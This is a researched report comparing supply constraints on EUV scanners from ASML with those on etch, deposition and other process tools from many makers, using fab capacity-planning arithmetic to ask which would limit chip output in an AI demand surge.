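# Many process-tool makers or one scanner maker: which chipmaking equipment would run short first in an AI demand surge

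## What scanners and process tools do, and who makes them

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment is the machinery that builds circuits on wafers, the thin silicon discs that chipmakers later cut into chips. The factories that use it are called fabs. A scanner is a lithography machine that projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive layer on the wafer. In this report, a process tool is any other machine that treats or measures wafers.

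ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the finest patterns. Many companies in the United States, Japan, Europe and China make process tools. This difference matters most when chipmakers all want to expand at once, as they do now that AI companies are buying so many chips.

### One layer, step by step

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above them. Fabs build the stack from the bottom up, repeating roughly the same steps for each layer. For example, a fab may need to cut trenches for wires in a layer of insulating material.

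The wafer goes first to a deposition tool, which lays down the insulating film. Deposition tools work in several ways. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react on the wafer's surface and leave a solid behind. Physical vapour deposition, common for metals, knocks atoms off a block of the material so that they land on the wafer. Atomic layer deposition builds the film one layer of atoms at a time, which is slow but makes the film very even.

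Next, a machine called a coater/developer coats the film with photoresist, or resist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The wafer then enters the scanner, which projects the image of a mask, in effect a stencil of the layer's pattern, onto the resist. The scanner exposes one rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, sliding the mask and wafer in opposite directions, and repeats this dozens of times until it has covered the wafer.

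Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light from lasers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres, and no lamp or laser emits it directly. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the company's machines produce it by firing laser pulses at tiny droplets of tin, 60,000 times a second in the latest commercial version, which turns each droplet into plasma that emits EUV light. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machines have to steer it with mirrors made of more than 100 precisely engineered layers.

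After exposure, the wafer returns to the coater/developer, where a liquid dissolves part of the resist and leaves the pattern. Fabs often measure the wafer at this point, because they can still strip the resist and try again. The etcher then makes the pattern permanent. Most etchers use a plasma of reactive gas, which etches the film wherever the resist has left it bare. Cleaning tools then remove the remaining resist and any debris.

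The last group of tools, metrology and inspection, checks the wafer without changing it. Metrology tools measure quantities that should have a known value, such as the width of a line or the thickness of a film. One of the most important is overlay, the accuracy with which a layer lines up with the one beneath it, where the tolerance is now about three nanometres. Inspection tools look for defects, such as particles or broken lines. Without these tools, a fab would discover a fault only weeks later, after spoiling thousands of wafers.

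An advanced wafer goes through this loop about 70 times, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. His figure is for logic wafers, which carry processors, at the "3-nanometre" generation (a label that no longer describes any one dimension on the chip). EUV scanners print about 20 of the 70 layers, and DUV scanners print the rest.

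A pass is one trip of one wafer through one tool. Scanners account for a small minority of passes. Patel says each wafer goes through thousands of steps, with dozens between one EUV exposure and the next. Even if there were only a thousand steps, the scanners' share would be 7 percent. Some of the other steps fall outside the simple loop above. Ion implanters shoot atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, furnaces heat the wafer, and polishing machines flatten it before the next layer goes on.

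Scanners make up a larger share of equipment spending than of machine numbers, because a scanner costs far more than an etcher. Patel puts lithography at about 30 percent of the cost of an advanced logic chip. The market research firm Yole Group, cited in DQIndia's *WFE market to hit $184 billion by 2030 for equipment and services*, puts patterning at a little over 26 percent of the equipment market in 2024, and deposition and etch-and-clean at over 20 percent each. Yole's patterning category also includes coater/developers and the machines that write masks, so scanners alone had a smaller share. Most of a fab's equipment budget therefore goes to process tools, spread over many machines.

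### The makers

An equipment class is all the tools that do one kind of job. The table lists the classes that matter most here, with their better-known makers.

| Equipment class | Job | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Print the finest layers | ASML |
| DUV scanners | Print the other layers | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Coater/developers | Apply and develop resist | Tokyo Electron, SCREEN |
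| Deposition tools | Add films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International, Naura, Piotech |
| Etchers | Remove film to form the pattern | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, AMEC, Naura |
| Cleaning tools | Remove resist and debris | SCREEN, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research |
| Metrology and inspection tools | Measure features and find defects | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, ASML |

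Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are Californian. Tokyo Electron is Japanese and has perhaps the most varied range. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited* lists coater/developers, etchers, deposition tools and cleaning machines among the company's products. ASM International, a Dutch company separate from ASML, specialises in atomic layer deposition and in epitaxy, the growth of crystalline films. ASML also sells some process tools in the sense used here. Its metrology and inspection machines brought in €825 million in 2025, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, or about 2.5 percent of its sales.

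Among Chinese toolmakers, AMEC is best known for etchers and Piotech for deposition tools, while Naura makes both. They have grown quickly as American export restrictions led foreign suppliers to pull back from the Chinese market. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reports that three Chinese equipment makers ranked among the world's 20 largest in 2025, up from one in 2022.

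A fab may have less choice of supplier than a row of six names suggests. "Deposition" covers dozens of different films, and two companies in the same row may sell machines for quite different ones. Whether a fab can replace one maker's tool with another's depends on the process step.

ASML is the largest equipment company by revenue, with 2025 sales of €32.7 billion, including €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading machines customers already had (ASML, 2026). Applied Materials (2025) reported $28.4 billion for the year to October 2025. Lam Research's revenue was $20.6 billion in calendar 2025 (Quartr, *Lam Research (LRCX) Q2 2026 earnings summary*, 2026). Tokyo Electron's sales were ¥2,443.5 billion in the year to March 2026, or about $16 billion at 150 yen to the dollar (Quartr, *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q4 2026 earnings summary*, 2026). KLA was fifth with $12.7 billion, according to its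 chief executive on an earnings call (StatementDog, *科磊 (KLAC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*).

At about $1.13 per euro, the rough average for 2025, the five companies' revenues add up to some $115 billion. Counterpoint Research's *WFE Revenue Up 12 percentage YoY in 2025* (2026) puts their total at $114 billion, or about 80 percent of the $143 billion for all makers of wafer equipment. The close match is partly luck, since the financial years differ and some of the companies also sell products outside chipmaking.

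TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists the same five companies in the same order but credits ASML with only $27.5 billion, roughly its sales in dollars without service income. China Daily, using data from the Japanese research firm Global Net, ranks Naura fifth instead of KLA. But Naura had not yet published its 2025 revenue when that ranking appeared, and TechInsights found no change in the top five from the year before, so KLA still appears to be fifth.

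Five companies hold 80 percent of the chipmaking equipment market, but they don't all compete for the same orders. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete directly in etch and deposition. KLA competes with them only slightly, and ASML has no competitor in EUV scanners.

### Spending, lead time and installed base

Wafer fab equipment (WFE) spending is the yearly worldwide spending on machines that make chips on wafers, excluding those that test and package finished chips. The industry association SEMI (2026) put it at $116.9 billion for 2025, including equipment for making masks and running the fab. SEMI's total for all chipmaking equipment, including testing and packaging, was $135.1 billion. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) puts wafer equipment at $129 billion for the same year. Counterpoint's figure, $143 billion, is higher because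 it includes servicing. It is safer to compare one firm's figures across years than to compare figures from different firms.

Forecasts of WFE spending have all been rising. In July 2026 SEMI put it at $143.9 billion for the year and did not expect it to reach $200 billion until 2028. By late October KLA expected spending in the mid-$150 billions for 2026 and above $200 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *KLA's 2027 Outlook Places the Wafer-Equipment Market Above $200 Billion* (2026). Lam Research also expects more than $200 billion in 2027. Its own sales have grown so fast that the 2025 ranking is already dated. EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026) reports sales of $8.2 billion for the September quarter, 54 percent more than a year earlier. Four such quarters would total nearly $33 billion.

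Chipmakers' spending on tools can rise because tools cost more or because fabs receive more of them. Lead time, the wait between ordering a tool and receiving it, is a better measure of a shortage because it lengthens when orders exceed a toolmaker's capacity. ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of machine orders that it had yet to turn into sales, about nineteen months' worth at that year's pace. This backlog is only a rough guide to the wait, since some customers order early for fabs they have not finished building.

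A scanner also can't start production as soon as it is delivered. ASML assembles an EUV scanner in the Netherlands, takes it apart, and flies it to the customer on several planes. Engineers then rebuild and retest it on site. Patel says this takes many months. Building a new fab takes even longer, at two to three years.

The installed base of a class of tools is all the tools of that class already working in fabs. Patel puts the installed base of EUV scanners at 250 to 300 and ASML's current output at about 70 a year, so a year's shipments enlarge the base by roughly a quarter. If ASML shipped no scanners next year, the world's fabs would still print about as many wafers as before, but growth from new scanners would stop. Chipmakers can also get more out of their existing tools by buying upgrades or running them for more hours a week.

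### Why AI demand reaches toolmakers

AI companies create demand for chipmaking tools indirectly, by buying or renting accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. Making accelerators takes both logic wafers and memory wafers. The memory is DRAM, the working memory of nearly all computers, and much of it sits beside the processor in stacks called high-bandwidth memory. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity built on Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of accelerators, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at the older 5-nanometre generation and 170,000 of DRAM. That is almost three memory wafers for every logic wafer, and every wafer goes through deposition, exposure and etching many times.

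For a few years chipmakers could meet part of this demand by moving capacity from phones and personal computers. Patel argues that this slack is gone because Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced logic chips, and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix. Making more accelerators now requires more fabs and more tools. SEMI's forecast for 2026 already reflects this, with spending on DRAM equipment rising 39 percent to $38.8 billion and spending on logic equipment rising 19 percent to $78.0 billion.

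Demand for tools can also grow faster than demand for wafers. Counterpoint expects the newest logic generation, at 2 nanometres, to need significantly more process steps than earlier ones, and new memory generations to need more lithography, with more deposition, etching and measurement to follow. A fab that switches to such a process needs more machines to produce the same number of wafers.

### One maker or several

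A wafer that misses any step is worthless, so a fab needs enough of every class of tool. Patel expects EUV scanners to become the scarcest by 2028 or 2029, because ASML and its suppliers can raise output only slowly, to a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Output of process tools might be easier to raise. If demand for AI chips surged, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and their smaller rivals could all build factories and hire at the same time, while EUV output would depend on a single company, ASML, and its supply chain.

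If four etch makers each raise output by 20 percent in a year, the total output of etchers rises by 20 percent, just as it would if a single company made them all and expanded at that pace. Having more makers helps only if it changes the pace, for instance because rivals afraid of losing orders build sooner than a monopolist would, or because a fab that cannot get a tool from one maker can buy it from another. It helps less if the makers all wait on the same parts.

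## How to tell which class of equipment limits chip output

If etch makers expand faster than ASML, only fabs that are short of etchers benefit. A fab short of scanners would just have more idle etchers. So before comparing many toolmakers with one, we need a way to tell which kind of tool is limiting output.

Operations researchers call the resource that limits output a bottleneck or a constraint. *Capacity Planning Challenges in a Global Production Network* (Biwer, Filipek and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the resource with the lowest capacity. In a fab, capacity has to be measured in finished wafers per hour rather than passes per hour, because each wafer goes through some kinds of tool far more often than others. The binding class is the kind of equipment that can support the fewest finished wafers per hour. Adding a tool raises output only if it belongs to that class, and only until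 another class becomes the limit.

### Counting the tools a fab needs

Four numbers determine how many wafers a class can support: the number of tools (*N*), the wafers each tool handles per hour while it runs (*r*), the share of time it is available (*u*), and the passes each wafer makes through the class (*v*). The fab's hourly output, *W*, is the smallest result across all classes:

$$W = \min_i \frac{N_i \, r_i \, u_i}{v_i}$$

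Chipmakers plan capacity with much the same arithmetic. *An Integration of Static and Dynamic Capacity Planning for a Ramping Fab* (Seidel, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how the German chipmaker Infineon calculates the load on each group of tools from processing times, uptime and the number of passes each product requires. *Forecasting Mix-Sensitive Semiconductor Fabrication Tool Set Requirements under Demand Uncertainty* (Page, 2001) does a similar calculation for lithography machines at Intel, which handle some products faster than others. One of Intel's demand forecasts required nine more lithography machines than another, worth about $72 million at the time, because it assumed a different mix of products.

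The example is a hypothetical fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month, or 68.5 an hour. The figure of 20 EUV passes for 3-nanometre logic comes from Patel. The scanner speed in the first row and all the etch figures are assumptions.

| Tool | Passes per wafer | Wafers per hour per tool | Share of time available | Passes per hour, whole fab | Tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner, assumed speed | 20 | 150 | 90% | 1,370 | 11 |
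| EUV scanner, Patel's speed | 20 | 75 | 90% | 1,370 | 21 |
| Etcher | 100 | 40 | 90% | 6,849 | 191 |

Patel's estimate that a gigawatt of AI chips takes about three and a half scanners is based on the slower speed, 75 wafers an hour. At that speed, the fab needs nearly twice as many scanners as it would at the faster one.

Good public figures for etching are harder to find. The nearest substitute is a simulated fab that Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues (2019) built for researchers to experiment on, described in *A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing*. It has 1,054 tools, including 366 for dry etching and 207 for lithography. That is fewer than two etch tools per lithography tool, compared with 17 in the table. The ratio would be even lower if counted by machine, because the paper counts each etching chamber as a tool and one machine often has several chambers.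 But the model's lithography tools are very slow, with each handling only about 11 wafers an hour if we divide the required exposures among them. The model is therefore a poor guide to how many etchers a leading-edge fab needs per EUV scanner, though it is useful for seeing how planners spread capacity across a fab.

Rounding affects which class of equipment limits output in the worked example. Eleven scanners at the assumed speed could handle 74 wafers an hour and 191 etchers just under 69, so the etchers limit output by a small margin. A planner who wanted the scanners to be the limit could instead buy 10 scanners and 208 etchers. The fab would then make about 49,300 wafers a month, and its etchers would be busy for 90 percent of the time they were available.

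The formula assumes that any tool in a class can do any of that class's work, but this is often untrue in real fabs. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) uses data from a fab with more than 1,000 machines, where some tools in a group can't perform all of the group's steps. In the model fab, the 366 etch tools belong to 21 types. A fab could have plenty of etchers and still be short of the one type that can cut a particular trench. Strictly speaking, the formula should treat each set of interchangeable tools as a separate class.

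### Scarcity depends on supply

Whether a class of equipment runs short depends on the number of tools required divided by the number suppliers can ship. A fab that needs 191 etchers and 11 scanners isn't more likely to run short of etchers just because it needs more of them, since doubling its output would take about twice as many of both.

Suppose chipmakers want to equip ten of these fabs in one year, which would take 110 scanners and 1,910 etchers. ASML makes about 70 EUV scanners a year, by Patel's count. Suppose also that etch makers can ship 1,500 suitable machines, a figure invented for this example. Chipmakers then need 1.57 times the available scanners and 1.27 times the available etchers. Both are short, but scanners have the higher ratio and so limit output, because ASML can supply enough for only six fabs.

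If etch makers could ship only 1,000 machines, the ratio of demand to supply for etchers would rise to 1.91. Etchers would limit chip output, and chipmakers could equip only five fabs. The class with the highest ratio limits output if that ratio is above one. If every ratio is below one, suppliers can meet demand.

At Patel's slower scanner speed, the ten fabs would need 210 scanners, three times what ASML could supply. ASML could equip three fabs, and 573 etchers would be enough to match those scanners. The slower EUV scanners are in practice, the more easily process-tool makers can keep up.

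The supply figure should include only tools that suppliers can deliver to these fabs, because chipmakers also buy etchers for older processes and to replace worn-out machines. TechInsights' *Chamber Shipments* (2026) tracks yearly unit counts by tool type, but toolmakers and industry groups publish most of their figures in dollars, so it is easy to mistake a tool's cost for a measure of its scarcity.

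Lithography's share of total equipment cost is a bad measure of whether scanners limit chip output. Analysts often track this share, which *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) calls lithography intensity. An EUV scanner costs $300 million to $400 million, according to Patel. If ASML doubled its prices and sold the same number of scanners, lithography intensity would jump, but fabs could still print only as many wafers as before. Tool counts are no better. Dry-etch tools are the most numerous in the model fab, at 35 percent of the total, yet its designers made lithography the constraint.

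A tool can hold up a fab even if it is not the most expensive or the most common. *Managing Variation in Near-Constraint Systems* (Farrelly, 1998) studied an Intel fab where everyone agreed that lithography was the constraint, but managers spent meeting after meeting on an ion implanter. The implanter had slightly more capacity than the lithography machines, but it broke down often and no other machine could do its work. Intel called such a tool a near-constraint.

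### Why fabs plan for scanners to be the limit

Expensive tools often limit a fab's output because planners arrange it that way. In the example fab, adding a tenth to lithography capacity takes roughly one more scanner, at $300 million or more, while adding a tenth to etching capacity takes 19 more etchers. The etchers cost less in total if each is under about $16 million, which is generally the case. It therefore makes sense to let cheaper tools stand idle some of the time so that the expensive ones always have wafers to process.

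This reasoning became popular through the theory of constraints, which Eliyahu Goldratt set out in a novel, *The Goal*. He advised finding the slowest step, keeping it busy and running everything else to suit it. An article published by the instrument maker INFICON quotes the novel's warning that a plant nears bankruptcy as it nears perfect balance. Intel followed the theory in the fab Farrelly studied, where lithography capacity determined how many wafers were started each week. *Optimizing Starts for Capacity, Velocity, and Output During the Ramp-Up Period* (Kalir and Rozen, 2018), by two Intel engineers, describes this as the traditional approach for new fabs too. As a fab fills with equipment, it starts as many wafers as its most expensive tools, typically lithography machines, can handle.

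Lead times gave planners another reason. In 2001 lithography machines had the longest lead times of any fabrication tool at Intel, 12 to 24 months according to Page. A fab that had bought too few of some other tool could expect to fix the shortage sooner. That advantage would shrink in a boom if lead times for process tools grew as well.

In *Fab manufacturing questions*, a SemiWiki forum thread started by jms_embedded, Scotten Jones, who has designed fabs, argues for balancing capacity as far as possible rather than planning for a constraint. He reasons that even EUV scanners cost less than everything else in the fab combined, so a plan that keeps only the scanners busy wastes a lot of money. He adds that tools are available only 85 to 95 percent of the time, and that the bottleneck moves from day to day or even hour to hour.

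Another contributor to the thread had only worked in fabs that planned for lithography to be the constraint, but said the longest queue was somewhere else about three-quarters of the time. A cheap etcher that kept failing could limit a fab for a whole year. These are recollections rather than measurements, but they fit Farrelly's account of the implanter. The queues on the factory floor may point to a different class of equipment from the one a capacity plan predicts.

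### How long spare capacity could absorb a shortage

In the model fab, the busiest lithography tools work for 93 to 98 percent of the time they are available, while the busiest tools in every other area work for less than 90 percent. If lithography stopped being the limit, the fab could make roughly 7 to 10 percent more wafers before tools in any other area became as busy as the lithography tools had been. Kalir and Rozen use similar figures in a simulation, with 97 percent for the constraint and 90 percent for the rest. However, Kalir is an author of both papers, and both sets of figures are modelling choices, so real fabs may have more or less slack.

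Moreover, this slack is already doing a job. Tools break down and wafers arrive unevenly, so queues grow quickly as a tool approaches full use. Kalir and Rozen approximate the time a wafer spends in the fab, *T*, as

$$T \approx T_0\left(1 + V\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

where *T*₀ is the time without queues, *ρ* is the share of the constraint's capacity in use and *V* measures variability. In their example *T*₀ is eight weeks and *V* is 0.12. A wafer then takes about 12 weeks at 80 percent use, 17 weeks at 90 percent and 39 weeks at 97 percent. For comparison, SemiAnalysis' *embracing chaos the imperfect art* describes a very large fab with about 250,000 wafers in process and 100,000 finished each month, which works out at two and a half months per wafer.

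Kalir and Rozen conclude that a new fab should run even its bottleneck tools below capacity. In their simulation, starting 15 to 20 percent fewer wafers than the tools could take gave 5 to 6 percent more finished wafers by the end of the build-up, because each wafer finished sooner. Once a fab is fully equipped, longer queues delay each wafer but don't reduce monthly output. A chipmaker with AI customers waiting might accept that delay, though Kalir and Rozen note that engineers learn faster how to raise the share of working chips when wafers finish sooner.

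Infineon's planners regularly choose between buying another tool and accepting longer queues. Seidel and colleagues explain that the planners set aside a margin of idle time for each tool and flag a bottleneck when the expected load cuts into it. The fab must buy another tool if the load would exceed all of the tool's time, but it can put off the purchase if the load would use up only part of the margin.

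How long the slack lasts depends on how much faster scanner capacity grows than etching capacity. If scanner capacity grew by 25 percent a year, roughly what ASML's current shipments add to the installed base, and etching capacity grew by 15 percent, etchers that started with 7 to 10 percent spare capacity would become the limit after 10 to 14 months. If etching capacity grew by 20 percent instead, the slack would last 20 to 28 months. With no new etchers, it would last four or five months. Spare capacity could therefore cover a late delivery or a year of slower growth, but not a lasting difference in growth rates.

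Even these estimates are generous, because the spare etchers are in existing fabs, and a new fab starts with no slack. A chipmaker can use the spare etchers only if it has room to add scanners beside them or if it sends its newly bought etchers elsewhere.

Other apparent reserves turn out to be small or unsuitable:

- Half-finished wafers can cover a breakdown. In Farrelly's fab, wafers took 95 hours on average to get from the implanter to lithography, with about 600 of them on the way at any time. An implanter failure lasting a day or two might cost no output, but the same stock would do little to replace a tool that never arrived.
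- Fabs have historically used about 80 percent of their capacity over the long run, according to Patel and Ahmad. Much of that unused capacity appears when demand is weak and scanners and etchers are idle together. In an AI boom, leading-edge fabs would have little of it.
- Fabs can also get more from the tools they have. Jones puts the output of tools in logic fabs at about half the theoretical maximum, and in memory fabs at 60 to 70 percent, but recovering the difference is slow work. Andelfinger, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, trained a neural network to choose which tools in a simulated fab to speed up, keep running longer or assign to different steps. With a limited number of changes, it raised throughput by about 1.8 percent in their largest test.

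### The claim in four premises

The claim that many toolmakers would outpace ASML means that, as chipmakers order equipment to make more AI chips, the ratio of tools required to tools available will be lower for every class of process tool than for EUV scanners. The argument for this claim has four premises.

1. Process-tool makers can stand in for one another. If only one company's etcher works for a certain step, that step is a class of its own with a single supplier, just as EUV is. A process with many such steps could be in a worse position than one that depends only on ASML. If there were 20 of them, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a shortage, the chance of at least one shortage would be 64 percent.

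2. Their expansions do not depend on the same inputs. Four etch makers may each have room to build more machines, but if every etcher needs a power supply from the same factory, the four together can ship only as many etchers as that factory can equip.

3. They choose to expand at least as fast as ASML. A toolmaker that could double its output may prefer to let its customers wait, especially if it remembers the last slump. The risk that it and its rivals all build too much may outweigh the fear of losing orders to them.

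4. Their extra tools do as much work as the existing ones. The formula multiplies the number of tools by their speed and availability. If the number of etchers rises by 20 percent but each new one does only 70 percent as much work, etching capacity rises by just 14 percent.

The claim can be true even if some of the four premises hold only approximately. Process-tool makers only have to keep up with ASML, which may not be hard. Patel forecasts that ASML's shipments will grow by only about 10 percent a year for the rest of the decade. If the two kinds of equipment are in balance today, process-tool makers would have to increase their shipments to leading-edge fabs at about the same rate. They would also have to match any increase in scanner speed, and supply more tools per wafer if new chips need more etching and deposition for every exposure.

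## How fast ASML can add EUV scanner capacity

ASML plans to expand much faster than the 10 percent a year that Patel expected in March 2026. In July ASML (2026) put its EUV capacity for the year at around 65 scanners. It planned to add 30 percent in 2027 and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 scanners and then 110. By October it was considering perhaps a dozen more, according to KSL's *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters report. Patel had expected 80 scanners in 2027 and a little over 100 only by the end of the decade.

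### Shipments and the installed base

The scanner counts in ASML's plans exclude its newest EUV scanners, called High-NA. NA stands for numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. A higher NA lets a scanner print finer patterns, but chipmakers have only begun to use High-NA scanners in production, and most EUV scanners in fabs are the older, low-NA kind. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* confirms that 65, 85 and 110 are all counts of low-NA scanners.

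ASML's 2025 total of 48 EUV scanners includes High-NA machines. ASML (2025) recorded one High-NA sale in the third quarter. Chief financial officer Roger Dassen reported two more in the fourth, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the January earnings call. That leaves at most 45 low-NA machines, so the increase to 65 in 2026 is at least 44 percent, rather than the 35 percent you get by comparing 65 with 48. ASML also expects to sell four or five High-NA scanners in 2026, which would bring that year's total to about 70, the same as Patel's figure.

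The table below starts from 300 scanners at the end of 2025, the top of Patel's range, and adds the planned low-NA shipments. The last row assumes ASML goes ahead with the increase it was investigating in July.

| Year | Low-NA scanners shipped | Installed base at year end | Growth of installed base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | up to 45 | 300 | |
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% |
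| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% |

The installed base grows more slowly than shipments because each year's machines are added to several years' worth of older ones. If the base started at 250 scanners, the bottom of Patel's range, it would grow 26 to 28 percent a year. A dozen extra machines in 2028 would raise that year's growth from 24 to 27 percent. These calculations leave out retirements and the months it takes to install a new scanner, so the number printing wafers at each date would be somewhat lower.

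If ASML then held its output at 110 a year, the base would reach 780 by the end of 2030, compared with the 700 Patel expected. But its annual growth would slow to 20 percent in 2029 and 16 percent in 2030. To keep the base growing at the same rate, ASML would have to ship more machines each year than the year before.

ASML plans the same percentage increases for immersion DUV scanners, which project light through a thin layer of water and print the most demanding DUV layers. Morningstar expects capacity to rise from 130 machines in 2026 to about 170 and then 220. Most layers of an advanced logic wafer still need DUV, so extra EUV scanners would be of little use without more DUV capacity.

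### Building more scanners in the same space

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told analysts in July that both 30 percent increases would fit into the company's existing buildings (Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026, call transcript). *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) also reports that ASML needs no new clean rooms. The company assembles its scanners in clean-room bays that it calls cabins, so its output depends on how many cabins it can use and how long each scanner occupies one.

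Building and testing an EUV scanner recently took about 22 weeks, and Dassen wants to cut that to 15 or 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Making 65 scanners a year at 22 weeks each means having about 28 under construction at any time, while making 110 a year at 15.5 weeks each means having about 33. ASML could therefore raise its output by almost 70 percent with only a fifth more cabins. This estimate may be slightly optimistic, because the 22-week figure dates from a few quarters before July, and the 65-a-year figure may already reflect some of the time saved.

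Some of the time saved comes from testing less. Dassen says ASML can do this without lowering quality and that customers are open to it. The risk is that more faults would appear when engineers rebuild and retest the machine at the customer's fab, and those faults would delay production instead of shipment. To free more cabins, ASML is looking for somewhere else to put the prototypes and research machines that occupy some of them.

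Customers still wait more than a year for delivery after ordering, according to TNW. Less than half of that is time in ASML's clean rooms, so cutting six or seven weeks helps more by freeing space than by shortening the wait. When an analyst asked in July how soon a decision to expand would increase shipments, Dassen gave no date but offered the 30 percent annual increases as a guide. ASML and its suppliers raise their production rates a little each quarter.

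This gradual approach is already yielding more scanners than investors expected. In January an analyst inferred from ASML's sales forecast that it would ship about 56 low-NA scanners in 2026. Six months later the company expected to ship 65. Customers finishing their fabs sooner may explain part of the difference, since Dassen had said in January that the forecast depended on their progress as well as ASML's.

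ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), but KSL reports that the first phase will not open before 2029. Any scanners beyond the 110 planned for 2028 will therefore have to come from the existing clean rooms.

### Getting more wafers from each scanner

ASML expects to add about 45 percent more wafer capacity in 2027 than in 2026 from only 30 percent more machines. Dassen explained that the 2026 shipments include an older model, the D, while nearly all the 2027 machines will be the faster E, with a few of its successor, the F. By these figures, the average scanner shipped in 2027 will be about 12 percent faster than in 2026.

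Counting machines therefore understates how fast printing capacity is growing. Suppose the 300 scanners in place at the end of 2025 are on average 70 percent as fast as those ASML ships in 2026. World EUV capacity would then grow by 31 percent in 2026 and 34 percent in 2027. The 70 percent is an assumption, but any figure below 100 gives faster growth than the 22 and 23 percent in the table. Process-tool makers would have to expand leading-edge capacity by about a third each year to keep up, unless chipmakers used some of the new scanner time to print more EUV layers on each wafer.

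ASML can also speed up scanners that customers already own. Fouquet says its upgrades cover every version of its low-NA EUV and immersion machines, and that customers are asking for new upgrades sooner. A 10 percent improvement across 300 scanners would add as much capacity as 30 average machines from the existing fleet, without using any cabins. Sales of servicing and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), up from €2.5 billion in the first. Servicing accounts for part of that increase, so the increase is only a loose measure of the capacity added by upgrades.

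A larger gain could come from a brighter light source. *ASML Set to Boost Chip Output 50% by 2030* (Zuhair, citing Reuters) reports that ASML has raised the power of its EUV source from 600 to 1,000 watts in tests and expects this to lift each scanner's output from 220 to 330 wafers an hour by 2030. ASML researcher Michael Purvis said the system met all the requirements it would face at a customer's fab. At 330 wafers an hour, 110 scanners would process as many wafers as 165 scanners running at 220 an hour.

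Source power rises by two-thirds but output by only half, because a scanner spends part of its time moving and positioning the wafer. Zuhair thinks the upgrade will work on the current E model and High-NA scanners, but heat could rule out older machines. A brighter source also needs more electricity, more cooling and more of the hydrogen that flows through the machine.

Zuhair's prospect of 50 percent more chips without new equipment or clean-room space holds only for the exposure step. A fab's process tools probably have closer to 10 percent spare capacity, and the fab would have to fit more of them into a building that may already be full. Upgrading scanners could therefore replace a shortage of scanners with a shortage of process tools or space.

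### The source, the optics and the stages

An EUV scanner has four main parts: the light source, the optics, and two moving platforms called stages, one for the mask and one for the wafer. Patel thinks all four are hard to make in larger numbers, mainly because they depend on small groups of specialised workers and suppliers. He says the supply chain includes more than ten thousand suppliers.

Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source. The laser hits each tin droplet three times, twice to expand and shape it and once to make it give off light. Patel says Cymer has its own complex supply chain but does not say which component would run short first. Cymer must also build more sources while preparing to make them more powerful.

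The German company Carl Zeiss makes the scanners' optics. Patel counts about 18 mirrors in each scanner, so building 65 scanners a year takes about 1,170 mirrors, and building 110 takes nearly 2,000. A small error in a mirror's curve or a flaw in one of its thin layers can ruin the mirror. These volumes are too low for mass production, and Patel calls the work artisanal. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it, and says a company can't train replacements quickly.

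The stages have to be both fast and accurate. Patel says they accelerate at about nine times gravity. Each part usually has to be accurate to less than one nanometre to keep overlay within tolerance, because the errors add up. Engineers therefore have to measure and align everything very carefully, which takes time even when all the parts have arrived. A brighter source makes this harder, because the stages must scan faster to give each area of the wafer the same amount of light.

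Patel based his ceiling of little more than 100 scanners a year partly on these suppliers. In March he thought Zeiss and others had not tried to expand much because they did not expect such high demand. According to KSL, however, Fouquet told investors in October that ASML's supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor.

ASML's plan for 110 scanners in 2028 is already ahead of Patel's timetable. Dassen says this is because ASML and its suppliers had invested earlier in the parts with the longest lead times and could now make fuller use of that capacity. The measures ASML is taking also fit Fouquet's account, since clearing research machines out of its cabins or finishing its tests six weeks sooner would help little if it were waiting for mirrors.

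Still, Fouquet was reassuring investors about output of perhaps 110 to 120 scanners, while Patel thinks the world needs a couple of hundred a year. Zeiss could supply enough for the lower number but not the higher one. TNW reports that ASML is also working with suppliers to remove bottlenecks, so some parts must be in short supply.

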